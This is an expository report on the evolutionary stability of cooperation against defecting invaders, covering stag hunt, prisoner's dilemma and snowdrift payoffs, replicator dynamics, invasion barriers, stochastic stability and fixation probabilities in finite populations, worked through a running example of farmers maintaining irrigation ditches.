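# Evolutionary stability of cooperation against exploitative invaders

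## The question and the terms it needs

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviors spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else is doing. It began in biology, as a way to explain animal contests without assuming that animals reason, and economists, anthropologists and philosophers have since applied it to human customs. A recurring question in all of these fields is whether cooperation that benefits a group's members will last when a newcomer arrives who can profit by defecting, that is, by not doing his part.

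### Four payoffs and two games

Suppose two farmers each look after the ditch that waters the other's field. Each can clear his ditch this season (cooperate) or leave it (defect), and neither knows what the other will do. Each farmer then gets one of four payoffs, which game theorists label R (reward), S (sucker's payoff), T (temptation) and P (punishment).

| One player's payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
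|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | S |
| Defect | T | P |

Suppose the water runs properly only when both ditches are clear, which is worth 5 to each farmer after his labour (R = 5). If neither works, they live off the rain, which is worth 3 (P = 3). If only one clears his ditch, he gets no water for his labour, which is worth 0 (S = 0), while his idle neighbour gets a thin flow worth 4 (T = 4). These values define the running stag hunt. If the idle farmer's flow improves so that T rises to 6 and nothing else changes, the game becomes the running prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a prisoner's dilemma by the ordering T > R > P > S, which the new values satisfy. They also meet the side condition that the average of T and S (here 3) is below R, so two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who cooperate.

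A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only his own. In the stag hunt example, a farmer who stops clearing his ditch while his neighbour keeps working drops from 5 to 4, and one who starts clearing while his neighbour stays idle drops from 3 to 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and the only two in which nobody randomises. Both are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone ends up worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, where T is 6, a farmer who defects on a working neighbour rises from 5 to 6, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

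Mutual cooperation is Pareto-superior to mutual defection in both games, which means it is better for at least one player and worse for none. Here it is better for both players, who each get 5 instead of 3. Each player still has a reason to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but neither has one in the stag hunt as long as each expects the other to cooperate.

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which a hunter who should stay at his post to catch a deer leaves to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, treats the game as a small model of the social contract. Both the state of nature and the contract must be equilibria, because otherwise the state of nature would be easy to leave and the contract would not last.

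### Why two equilibria call for a further argument

*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) quotes John Nash's reason for expecting people who reason well to play an equilibrium. A rational prediction should be unique, the players should be able to use it, and knowing it should not lead any of them to act against it. In the running example, the stag hunt, both equilibria meet the last condition, so the prediction is not unique, and a player who knows only that the outcome will be an equilibrium still does not know what to do.

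Game theorists have proposed many stricter definitions of equilibrium to reduce the number of candidates. These do not help here because strict equilibria satisfy all the established ones, as van Damme and Carlsson (1993) point out in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. Selecting an equilibrium therefore requires a separate argument, and most of the debate has been about two criteria.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. In the running stag hunt, that is mutual cooperation. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Against such an opponent, cooperating earns (5+0)/2 = 2.5 and defecting earns (4+3)/2 = 3.5, so mutual defection is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the one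 where a player loses more by switching alone. That loss is 1 at mutual cooperation (5−4) and 3 at mutual defection (3−0).

With the same payoffs, if p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 5p on average and defecting earns 4p + 3(1−p). The two are equal at p = 3/4, so a player who is less than 75 percent sure that the other will cooperate does better to defect.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used both criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) and put payoff dominance first, so in their theory the farmers clear their ditches. According to van Damme, they assumed that rational players can rely on collective rationality, but he does not find their arguments fully convincing. Van Damme and Carlsson remark that Harsanyi and Selten themselves knew the justification was questionable.

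The usual defence of payoff dominance is that players know they would agree to cooperate if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson offer a bet as a counterexample. A person who accepts it wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But accepting is worthwhile only for someone more than 90 percent sure that the stranger will accept, and Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

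Carlsson and van Damme worked out a positive argument for risk dominance, which van Damme's survey presents for a game of the same shape as the running stag hunt. With the numbers used here, R stays at 5 and S at 0, P is an uncertain quantity x, and T is x+1, so x = 3 gives exactly the running stag hunt. Each player sees a private estimate of x with a very small error. If x is above 4, defecting is best whatever the other player does, and if x is below 0, cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

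A player whose estimate is just under 4 faces at least a roughly even chance that the other player defects, because the other's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower. At those odds defecting earns more, so the player defects too. The same reasoning then applies to successively lower estimates until x = 2, where cooperating and defecting both earn 2.5 against even odds. A similar argument that starts from low estimates and works upward shows that players cooperate below x = 2. In the running stag hunt x is 3, so players defect even when they know their payoffs almost perfectly, and making the error smaller does not change this.

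Harsanyi later changed his mind about putting payoff dominance ahead of risk dominance. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from those incentives how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable one. In the stag hunt, this method selects the risk-dominant equilibrium over the payoff-dominant one.

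None of this carries over cleanly to larger groups. Van Damme and Carlsson compared four selection rules that give identical answers for two hunters. If three hunters must all hold their posts for the hunt to succeed, and a share of the stag is worth 1, their formulas imply that a hunter should settle for hare once a hare is worth 0.50, 0.38, 0.33 or 0.25, depending on the rule. The rules differ because they make different assumptions about what players believe, particularly about how correlated the other players' beliefs and choices are. It is hard to see how to establish those beliefs for a real group.

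### Strategies that spread by success

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) dropped the assumption that players reason about one another. They wanted to explain why animals of the same species so often fight by fairly harmless rules (male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs), and they doubted that the good of the species could explain it. In their model, each animal has a strategy, and the payoff from a contest measures what the contest contributes to the animal's reproductive success, so strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves.

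In an imagined population, nearly everyone plays the same strategy, called the resident, while a few invaders play something else. The resident is, roughly, an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if no rare invader would do better than it.

Maynard Smith and Price tried this on five fighting strategies, with 2,000 simulated contests for each pairing. "Mouse" never fights dangerously and runs from any opponent that does. "Hawk" always fights all out. In a population of Mice, a Mouse averaged 29 points and a Hawk 80, so Hawks would spread. But in a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so an all-Hawk population would not last either. "Retaliator" fights by the rules until its opponent breaks them. Retaliators averaged 29 against each other, and no other strategy did better against them, although Mouse did equally well. That tie matters because if Mice come to exceed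 about 7 percent of the population, a strategy that probes its opponents for weakness replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

In biology, a strategy's fitness governs how fast it spreads, and for animals this comes down to offspring. The same arithmetic works when strategies spread in other ways, such as imitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule in which each person compares their last payoff with that of someone chosen at random and, if the other person did better, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule leads to the replicator dynamics, the standard equations for strategies that multiply in proportion to their success. People can also learn from their own results. In a market, a firm whose way of dealing earns more can expand, and its market share then measures how common that way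 of dealing has become. Software is even closer to biological reproduction, since users copy the programs that work well for them and delete the others.

Anyone who borrows the models in this way has to check that the payoffs in the table determine which strategies spread. If customers choose a program for its price, how well it does against other programs may have little to do with its fitness. The rule by which strategies change also matters. Pure imitators cannot take up a strategy that nobody around them uses, so a population of imitators who all cooperate will go on cooperating, even in the running prisoner's dilemma, until a defector arrives from outside. Learners who can work out the payoff of an untried option can start defecting without one. But these learners are not reliably more rational in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a result by Hofbauer and Sandholm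 (2011) that, under two such learning rules, a strategy can survive even though another strategy does better in every circumstance.

Some hoped that evolution would also solve the equilibrium selection problem, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has not done so yet. Theorists now have several competing definitions of evolutionary stability, where before they had several competing refinements of equilibrium. They can at least now ask whether a strategy spreads faster than its rivals, which can often be observed, whereas players' beliefs about each other's beliefs rarely can.

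### Exploiters and merely cautious players

Some defectors exploit no one. In the basic stag hunt that Skyrms uses, hunting hare pays 3 whatever the other player does, hunting stag together pays 4, and hunting stag alone pays 0 (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 3). A hare hunter hurts a partner who hunts stag, leaving him with 0 instead of 4. But the hare hunter is only being cautious, and he gains nothing from the stag hunter's presence, since his hare is worth 3 either way. David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, which Skyrms also discusses, works the same way, because a man who will not row gets nowhere whether or not the other one does.

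An exploitative invader, by contrast, lowers the payoff of the residents it meets and also gains from their cooperation. It gains T − P, the difference between what a defector earns against a cooperator (T) and what it earns against another defector (P).

| Game | Cost of leaving mutual cooperation alone (R − T) | Cost of leaving mutual defection alone (P − S) | Defector's gain from a partner's cooperation (T − P) |
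|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's stag hunt | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Running stag hunt | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Running prisoner's dilemma | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Skyrms still calls the game a stag hunt if it includes a small gain of this sort. For example, a hare hunter faces less competition for hares when the other hunter goes after the stag.

His game and the running stag hunt differ only in the last column. Adding 1 to both payoffs that a player can get from a cooperating partner turns his game into the running one without changing the comparison between cooperating and defecting, so a player needs the same 75 percent confidence in both. Knowing that a defector exploits its partners is therefore not enough to know whether defecting earns more than cooperating. A lone defector among cooperators earns more than they do only if T is greater than R, and in the running stag hunt it gets 4 from them while they get 5 with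 each other.

A promise to cooperate is less credible when defectors gain from exploiting cooperators. A hare hunter in Skyrms's game has nothing to gain by luring someone else to the stag. But in the stag hunt used as this report's example, a defector gets 4 instead of 3 if his partner cooperates, so he would promise to cooperate whether he meant it or not. Robert Aumann argued in 1990, for a game with this feature, that talking beforehand cannot create trust, and van Damme adopts his argument.

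To judge an actual case, one first writes down the four payoffs and checks whether a rare defector earns more than the residents. If cooperation and defection can each resist rare invaders of the other type, one then works out which of them the population will mostly be in as new mutants or experimenters keep arriving. Next, one adds features of real groups that the basic game leaves out, one at a time: repeated dealings with the same partner, a tendency to meet one's own kind, ways of recognising a cooperator in advance, and punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff. The resulting predictions then need to be tested against experiments with people, microbes and AI agents before anyone uses them to judge how AI developers will behave.

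## Writing the payoffs and testing a rare defector

With the four payoffs written down, testing a rare defector takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let A be the resident strategy and B the invader, and let E(A,B) stand for the payoff to a player who uses A against a player who uses B. If a small share ε of the population uses B and players meet at random, the average payoffs are:

- residents: (1−ε)E(A,A) + εE(A,B)
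- invaders: (1−ε)E(B,A) + εE(B,B)

When ε is tiny, almost every opponent is a resident, so the left-hand terms settle the comparison unless they are equal. If they are equal, the rare meetings with invaders settle it. Maynard Smith's definition of 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, follows from this. A is an ESS if, for every other strategy B, either

1. E(A,A) > E(B,A), or
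2. E(A,A) = E(B,A) and E(A,B) > E(B,B).

If both players using A is a strict equilibrium, then E(A,A) > E(B,A) for every other strategy B. A strict symmetric equilibrium is therefore always an ESS, whatever payoffs invaders get against each other. In the running examples, both stag hunt equilibria meet this condition, but cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not.

If T is exactly 5 in the farmers' game and the other payoffs are unchanged, a lone defector earns the same as the cooperators. But two defectors who meet get 3 each, while a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0, so cooperation fails the tie-break and defectors spread, slowly at first.

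Sometimes an invader ties with the resident on both counts. The resident is then neutrally stable, meaning that no rare invader earns more than it does, but at least one earns the same. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulations, Retaliator ties with Mouse in this way because the two never fight dangerously with each other. Selection favors neither, so their shares can drift by chance. Such ties are common in repeated games, where two strategies can behave identically until someone defects.

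### From payoffs to population shares

The definition of an ESS leaves out how a population changes. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied that part. They let the number of players using each strategy grow at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff. The population as a whole then grows at the average payoff, and each strategy's share changes at the difference between the two:

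rate of change of a share = share × (the strategy's payoff − the population average)

This is the replicator equation. If x is the share of cooperators and everyone else defects, it simplifies to

dx/dt = x(1−x)g,

where g is the cooperators' average payoff minus the defectors'. As long as both types are present, x(1−x) is positive, so cooperators gain ground when g is positive and lose it when g is negative.

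Taylor and Jonker proved that, except with degenerate payoff tables, a population at an ESS returns to it after a small disturbance. With three or more strategies, a state can be stable in this way without being an ESS. With only two, such as cooperating and defecting, a state is an ESS exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation, so either test works.

In the running stag hunt example, cooperators earn 5x and defectors earn 4x + 3(1−x), or 3 + x. The difference g is 4x − 3, which is positive when x is above 3/4. With 90 percent cooperators, cooperating earns 4.5 and defecting earns 3.9, so the defectors dwindle. With 70 percent, cooperating earns 3.5 and defecting earns 3.7, so cooperation collapses. The basin of attraction of mutual cooperation therefore runs from 3/4 to 1, and its invasion barrier is 1/4. The 3/4 threshold equals the confidence a single farmer needed before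 clearing his ditch, because a partner drawn at random cooperates with probability x.

For any stag hunt the barrier protecting cooperation is

(R−T) / [(R−T) + (P−S)],

which here is 1/(1+3). It is above 1/2 exactly when cooperation is risk-dominant. If T rises from 4 to 4.5 in the farmers' game, the barrier falls from 1/4 to 1/7. At T = 4.9 it is about 3 percent, and at T = 5 it is gone. Cooperation is an ESS at 4 and also at 4.9, but in the second case a handful of defectors is enough to destroy it. *Evolutionary Stable Strategies in Games with Fuzzy Payoffs* (2015) accordingly treats the height of the barrier as a measure of how vulnerable a population is.

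Invaders who defect only some of the time are easier to resist. If they defect in half of their meetings, they must make up half of the population to do as much damage as full-time defectors do when they make up a quarter. The barrier of 1/4 therefore holds against every invader in this game, including those that randomise.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, defectors earn 6x + 3(1−x), or 3 + 3x, and g is 2x − 3. Because g is negative for every x, cooperation has no barrier. One defector in a thousand is enough to start a decline that ends with everyone defecting. Defectors earn more than cooperators throughout the decline. At the halfway point, for example, they earn 4.5 and cooperators earn 2.5. But the average payoff in the population, 3 + 2x², falls from 5 to 3, so the defectors end up earning less than the cooperators did at the start.

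Now suppose that one clear ditch brings some water to both fields, so that a farmer who works alone gets 4 instead of 0, while T stays at 6. The payoffs are now R = 5, S = 4, T = 6 and P = 3. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind a drift, each of whom would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Defectors can still invade, because a defector among cooperators earns 6 while the cooperators earn 5 with each other. But cooperators now earn 4 + x and defectors 3 + 3x, which are equal at x = 1/2. When x is lower, cooperators earn more, so the invasion stops when half the farmers defect. The average payoff is then 4.5, down from 5 before the first defector arrived.

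A single strategy of cooperating half the time is also an ESS here, although it is not a strict equilibrium. Every strategy earns 4.5 against it, so its stability depends on the tie-break, which compares how it does against an invader with how the invader does against itself. It earns more against cooperators than they earn against each other (5.5 versus 5), and the same is true for defectors (3.5 versus 3).

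| Game | R, S, T, P | Lone defector among cooperators | How the invasion ends | Average payoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running stag hunt | 5, 0, 4, 3 | Earns 4 against their 5 | Defectors die out if they start below 1/4 | 5 |
| Snowdrift game | 5, 4, 6, 3 | Earns 6 against their 5 | Defectors stop at 1/2 | 4.5 |
| Running prisoner's dilemma | 5, 0, 6, 3 | Earns 6 against their 5 | Defectors take over | 3 |

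*Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) describes the differences between these games in terms of greed and fear. Greed is an incentive to defect against a cooperator (T > R), and fear is an incentive to defect against a defector (P > S). The stag hunt has only fear, the snowdrift game has only greed, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. Greed allows a rare defector to invade a population of cooperators, and the cooperators then persist only if there is no fear.

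Mutual cooperation yields 5 and mutual defection 3 in every row of the table, so cooperation is always Pareto-superior, yet it ends in three different ways. Being better for everyone does not protect cooperation, because a lone defector among cooperators gets T, never P. The outcome depends on whether T is greater than R and, if it is not, on how large the barrier is.

### Groups that need several cooperators

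Many joint efforts involve more than two people. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) models them as groups of n players drawn at random from a large population. Cooperating reduces a player's payoff by c, which is between 0 and 1. If at least k members cooperate, everyone in the group gets a benefit of 1, including the defectors. Otherwise nobody gets the benefit. A player's choice therefore affects whether the group gets the benefit only when exactly k−1 of the others cooperate.

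If all n members have to cooperate, the probability that the other n−1 do so is x^(n−1), and cooperators do better than defectors when this exceeds c. The tipping point is therefore c^(1/(n−1)). When the cost is half the benefit, the tipping point is 0.50 in pairs, 0.71 in groups of three and 0.87 in groups of six, so the invasion barrier shrinks from 0.50 in pairs to about 0.13 in groups of six. A tipping point of 0.50 in groups of six would require a cost of only 1/32 of the benefit.

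These defectors exploit no one in the sense used earlier, because a defector ruins the project for himself as well and gets 0 whatever the others do. Cooperation in large groups is fragile here because one defector is enough to ruin the project.

If the number of cooperators needed to produce the benefit, k, is less than the group size n, a defector in a fully cooperative group gets the benefit without bearing the cost, so universal cooperation is no longer stable. Cooperation can then survive only in a mix with defection, and only if a cooperator's contribution is decisive often enough to justify its cost. De Jaegher shows that the chance of being decisive is greatest when a share (k−1)/(n−1) of the population cooperates. For groups of six, this maximum is 0.41 if two or five cooperators are needed and 0.35 if three or four are.

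With a cost of 0.5, cooperation dies out in groups of six for every threshold from two to five. If one cooperator is enough, about 13 percent of the population ends up cooperating. If all six are needed, cooperation can last, provided the population starts with more than 87 percent cooperators. De Jaegher's main result is that making a task harder can help cooperation in this way, since nobody can shirk without the task failing when everyone is needed. At a lower cost, cooperation can also last with intermediate thresholds. If the cost is 0.3 and four of the six are needed, a population that starts above 48 percent cooperators settles at about 71 percent.

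De Jaegher takes the size of a basin of attraction as the probability that the population ends up there, which assumes that every starting mixture is equally likely. That is a strong assumption for a real population, whose starting mixture depends on its history. A large basin around cooperation does not help if everyone is defecting today, and if everyone is cooperating, the invasion barrier matters more than the size of the basin.

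Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, studied groups in which extra cooperators keep adding to the benefit after the threshold is met. Their example is lionesses hunting in Etosha National Park, Namibia, where two drive the prey towards one or two others lying in wait. This kind of hunt needs at least three lionesses, and four do it better.

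In the model, N players form a group, and each cooperator pays a cost c. If at least M players cooperate, the contributions are multiplied by a factor F and shared equally among all N. If fewer than M cooperate, the contributions are lost. Pacheco and colleagues mention three men in a boat, two of whom must row, as the simplest interesting case. If rowing costs 1 and F is 2.4, each rower adds 0.8 to everyone's payoff once at least two are rowing.

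| The other two men | Payoff for rowing | Payoff for sitting idle |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rows | −1 | 0 |
| One rows | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both row | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Across random crews, rowing has a higher average payoff than idling when between 1/2 and 5/6 of the population rows. If less than 1/2 rows, rowing disappears. If more than 1/2 rows, the population settles at 5/6 rowers. This happens even if everyone rows at first and a single idler joins, in which case the average payoff falls from 1.4 to about 1.1. The game combines the tipping point of a stag hunt with the partial invasion of a snowdrift game.

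Pacheco and colleagues found the same pattern for larger groups and other thresholds. If F is too small, everyone ends up defecting. A middle range of F produces a tipping point at a share of cooperators below M/N and a stable mixture at a share above it. If F is greater than N, a cooperator in a successful group gets back more than he puts in, so full cooperation is stable and only the tipping point remains. *Dying to cooperate* describes a later extension in which a larger prize requires a higher threshold. Cooperation rises to meet the new threshold if the population can reach it and otherwise falls.

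All of this assumes a very large population. Within any one group, a defector earns more than each cooperator by exactly the cost c. Cooperators can earn more on average only by belonging to successful groups more often, which is impossible if the whole population is one group. Pacheco and colleagues calculated what happens in groups of ten with a threshold of five and F = 12. In a population of ten, cooperators always earn less than defectors. In a population of 20, they earn more only when about half the population cooperates. In a population of 40, there is a single tipping point, as in a very large population. The large-population formulas may therefore give the wrong direction of change for a dozen firms or villages.

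Mixing group sizes can lead to further outcomes. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games (2026)* combines two-player and three-player games in one population. For some payoffs, the population ends up either fully cooperative or in a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, depending on its initial composition.

### Where the test goes wrong

The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from its inputs, such as using payoffs for the wrong game. A defector can profit while a cooperator suffers in both the prisoner's dilemma and the running stag hunt example, but anyone who sees this happen is likely to think of a prisoner's dilemma. Pacheco and colleagues note that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry framed most of their discussion of the major transitions in evolution as a prisoner's dilemma, then remarked that a rowing game of the stag hunt kind might be a better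 model.

When T is close to R, a small measurement error can change whether a rare defector appears able to invade. Payoffs can also vary with conditions. *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025) gives an equation for a group game in which extra cooperators make contributing more worthwhile in one environment and less worthwhile in the other. For example, in groups of three, a lone contributor might get back 0.8 of his cost, with full cooperation raising this return to 1.8 in the good environment and lowering it to 0.2 in the bad one. Cooperation then takes over in the good environment if more than about 24 percent of the population cooperates at the start, and always dies out in the bad one. If the two environments alternate at random, full cooperation is stable only if the bad one occurs less than half the time. An observer who measures payoffs only in the good environment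 would classify the game as a stag hunt and could be badly wrong about the long run.

A resident strategy that resists one invader may fall to another. Suppose that a few farmers in the running stag hunt start digging channels at night to divert their neighbours' water. A diverter gets 6 from a cooperator, who is left with 0. He gets only 2 from an idle farmer or another diverter, because the digging is wasted, while an idle farmer still gets 3 from a diverter. Cooperators resist idle farmers, who get 4 from a cooperator when cooperators get 5 from each other, but diverters can invade because they get 6. Once diverters have driven out the cooperators, idle farmers do better than diverters and replace them. The population ends up in mutual defection with no diverters left, so the final population doesn't show that diverters caused the change.

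Golman and Page (2009) analysed stag hunts with predators of this kind in *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions*. They observed that a community may have several ways of sharing water, some of which predators can exploit. They also found that the learning rule matters only when there are more than two actions. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 3 and each of two joint projects pays 1 plus 5 times the share of people who have joined it. Suppose 38 percent of people start in one project, 30 percent in the other and 32 percent with the safe action. The projects then pay 2.9 and 2.5. If people switch to whichever action pays best, they all end up with the safe one. If they learn by imitation instead, the larger project also grows, because it pays more than the average of 2.8. It soon passes the 40 percent share at which it beats the safe action,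 and everyone ends up in it.

With three strategies, there is often no simple formula for the tipping point. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) adds a protective strategy to cooperation and defection, then follows the replicator equation from 45,451 starting mixtures. All but one led to full cooperation, full defection or a roughly even mixture of defectors and protectors. The mixture of defectors and protectors was stable, but populations that began with very many defectors still went to full defection.

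Letting players choose how much to contribute adds invaders to check. Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, found that contributing exactly the threshold amount is only a fragile ESS, since players who contribute nothing can invade. In two-player games, every ESS has a single barrier, a share of the population below which any invader fails. According to *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2022), an ESS in some four-player games has no such barrier. It resists each invader below some share, but no single share is safe against all of them.

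*Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) proves that a strategy cannot randomise if it is to resist several kinds of invader arriving together. Suppose that the residents in a snowdrift game all cooperate half the time, and that a few full-time cooperators and somewhat fewer full-time defectors enter. Cooperation is now slightly more common than 1/2, so the defectors earn more than the residents, which they could not have done if they had entered alone. Strategies that do not randomise can resist several kinds at once, but with m kinds of invader, the share of each that they are sure to resist may be only the barrier against a single kind divided by m.

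Finally, the invaders may not be rare. *Evolutionary games on graphs* states the general rule that an ESS resists invasion only until the mutants reach a critical frequency. In the stag hunt example, cooperation recovers if defectors replace 20 percent of the farmers but collapses if they replace 30 percent. In the groups of six where everyone must cooperate, 15 percent is enough to cause collapse. A merger, a wave of migration or a program that many users adopt on the same day can bring in that many defectors at once, even if each would have failed alone.

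Taylor and Jonker showed that a subgroup whose members share their gains to keep their proportions fixed can invade some states that are stable when each player keeps his own payoff. In their example, the subgroup as a whole earns more than the residents, but one of its two types does much better than the other. Without sharing, that type outgrows the other, the subgroup loses its advantage, and the population returns to its original state.

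A block also forms more easily in a small population. If ten farmers in the running stag hunt are paired at random, a single defector earns 4 on average and the cooperators earn about 4.4. With two defectors, both types earn about 3.9. With three, the defectors earn more than the cooperators, and three farmers could happen to try defecting in the same season.

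## Finding which equilibrium lasts under repeated mutation

If people keep experimenting and making mistakes, three of the ten farmers in the stag hunt will eventually defect in the same season, which can make cooperation collapse. Likewise, if everyone is idle, enough farmers will eventually happen to clear their ditches together to restore cooperation. Both equilibria recover from small disturbances, but neither lasts forever. The remaining question is what share of its time the population spends in each.

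### Counting mutations

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long-Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, worked out how to find which equilibrium lasts under repeated mutation. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, describe a simple version of the model. Each season, every player chooses one of two actions and uses it against all the others. He chooses the action that would have been best against their choices last season, but with a small probability ε he chooses the other one. Economists call this a mutation, although it may be an experiment or a mistake.

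Without mutations, a population that reaches universal cooperation or universal defection stays there. Mutations let it move from any state to any other, so the share of time it spends in each state settles at a value that doesn't depend on where it started.

Suppose 20 farmers are all cooperating in the running stag hunt and four of them mutate. Each remaining cooperator now faces 15 cooperators and 4 defectors. Cooperating would earn him 3.95 (75/19) and defecting 3.79 (72/19), so he keeps cooperating, and the four mutants also go back to it. If five mutate instead, each remaining cooperator faces 14 cooperators and 5 defectors. Cooperating would earn him 3.68 and defecting 3.74, so he defects, and within two seasons everyone is defecting.

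Leaving universal defection takes 16 mutants, though 15 can be enough if the farmers revise one at a time and an idle one happens to go first. The probability of five mutations in one season is roughly proportional to ε⁵, and that of sixteen to ε¹⁶. Each tenfold drop in ε therefore increases the time spent in defection relative to cooperation by a factor of about 10¹¹. As ε approaches zero, the share of time spent in defection approaches one.

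An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there in this limit. *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* traces the concept to Foster and Young (1990). In the stag hunt example, only mutual defection is stochastically stable, although mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff.

In a large population, the number of mutations needed to leave an equilibrium is the number of players times the equilibrium's invasion barrier, which is 1/4 for cooperation and 3/4 for defection. The risk-dominant equilibrium, here defection, has the larger barrier, so mutation counting and risk dominance select the same equilibrium in every two-player stag hunt. With the other payoffs unchanged, mutual cooperation would have to be worth more than 7 for this process to select it.

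Players in Young's model see only a sample of past choices. Each one picks the best reply to that sample and occasionally makes a mistake. If the sample contains ten choices, three mistaken defections are enough to make defecting the best reply in a cooperative population, while it takes eight mistaken acts of cooperation to make cooperating the best reply in a population of defectors. Later players may see the same mistakes in their own samples and respond in the same way, so the change can spread without further mistakes. This model also selects defection, because fewer mistakes are needed to reach it than to leave it.

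### When one defector takes over

In the models above, several players have to deviate at about the same time, but one defector can be enough in a small population where reproduction or imitation is partly random. The usual model is the Moran process. At each step, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. The population size N stays fixed, and one of the two types eventually disappears.

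Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, define fitness as 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection. If w is 0, the game has no effect, and a single newcomer's descendants take over with probability 1/N. Selection favors the newcomer if its chance of taking over, the fixation probability ρ, is higher than 1/N. The formula is

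ρ = 1 / (1 + the sum over k = 1, …, N−1 of the products (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂)…(gₖ/fₖ)),

where fᵢ is an invader's fitness when there are i invaders and gᵢ is a resident's. For one defector among nine cooperators in the running stag hunt, with w = 0.1, the calculation is as follows.

| Defectors | Defector's payoff | Cooperator's payoff | Cooperator's fitness ÷ defector's | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
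| 1 | 4.00 | 4.44 | 1.034 | 1.034 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 1.000 | 1.034 |
| 3 | 3.78 | 3.33 | 0.965 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 2.78 | 0.930 | 0.928 |
| 5 | 3.56 | 2.22 | 0.894 | 0.830 |
| 6 | 3.44 | 1.67 | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| 7 | 3.33 | 1.11 | 0.820 | 0.583 |
| 8 | 3.22 | 0.56 | 0.782 | 0.456 |
| 9 | 3.11 | 0.00 | 0.743 | 0.339 |

The products add up to 6.913, so ρ is 1/7.913, or 12.6 percent. A newcomer with no advantage would have a 10 percent chance of taking over. Selection favors the defector even though he starts out earning less than the cooperators, because he is at a disadvantage only while he is the sole defector.

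The last product in the table, 0.339, is the ratio of a single cooperator's chance of takeover to a single defector's. A single cooperator among nine defectors therefore takes over with probability 0.126 × 0.339, or 4.3 percent. If mutations are equally common in both equilibria and so rare that each invasion ends before the next begins, the ten farmers spend about 75 percent of their time in mutual defection. With 20 farmers and the same w, they spend 88 percent of their time there.

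Nowak and colleagues found a simple test for whether selection favors a newcomer when w is small and the population is large. For a defector entering a population of cooperators, the condition is

P + 2T > S + 2R.

In the running stag hunt, the left side is 3 + 8 = 11 and the right side is 0 + 10 = 10, so selection favors the defector. Dividing the two sides by three gives the average payoffs of defectors and cooperators, respectively, when a third of the population defects, which is why the test is called the one-third rule. When each strategy is a best reply to itself, selection favors a single invader if the residents' invasion barrier is below 1/3. In this game the barrier is 1/4.

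The 1/3 comes from the sum in the formula. With very weak selection, each product is close to 1 minus w times the sum of the defectors' payoff advantages up to that point. The advantage with one defector present enters every product, while the advantage with N−1 defectors enters only the last, so the early stages count for more and the weighted average share of defectors is 1/3. The ratio between the two chances of takeover depends only on the last product, which weights every stage equally. In a large population, payoffs are then compared at a defector share of 1/2, as they are for risk dominance.

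The two tests can give different results. If T is 3.4 instead of 4, the invasion barrier of cooperation is about 0.35. Weak selection then opposes a single defector in populations of more than 53, but defection is still risk-dominant, and mutation counting still selects it.

With the original payoffs, the exact condition, which includes N, holds for every population size. Nowak and colleagues call a strategy evolutionarily stable in a population of size N if a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents and a less than 1/N chance of taking over. Under weak selection, defection in the running stag hunt example meets this definition at every population size, while cooperation never does, even though it is an ESS by the standard definition.

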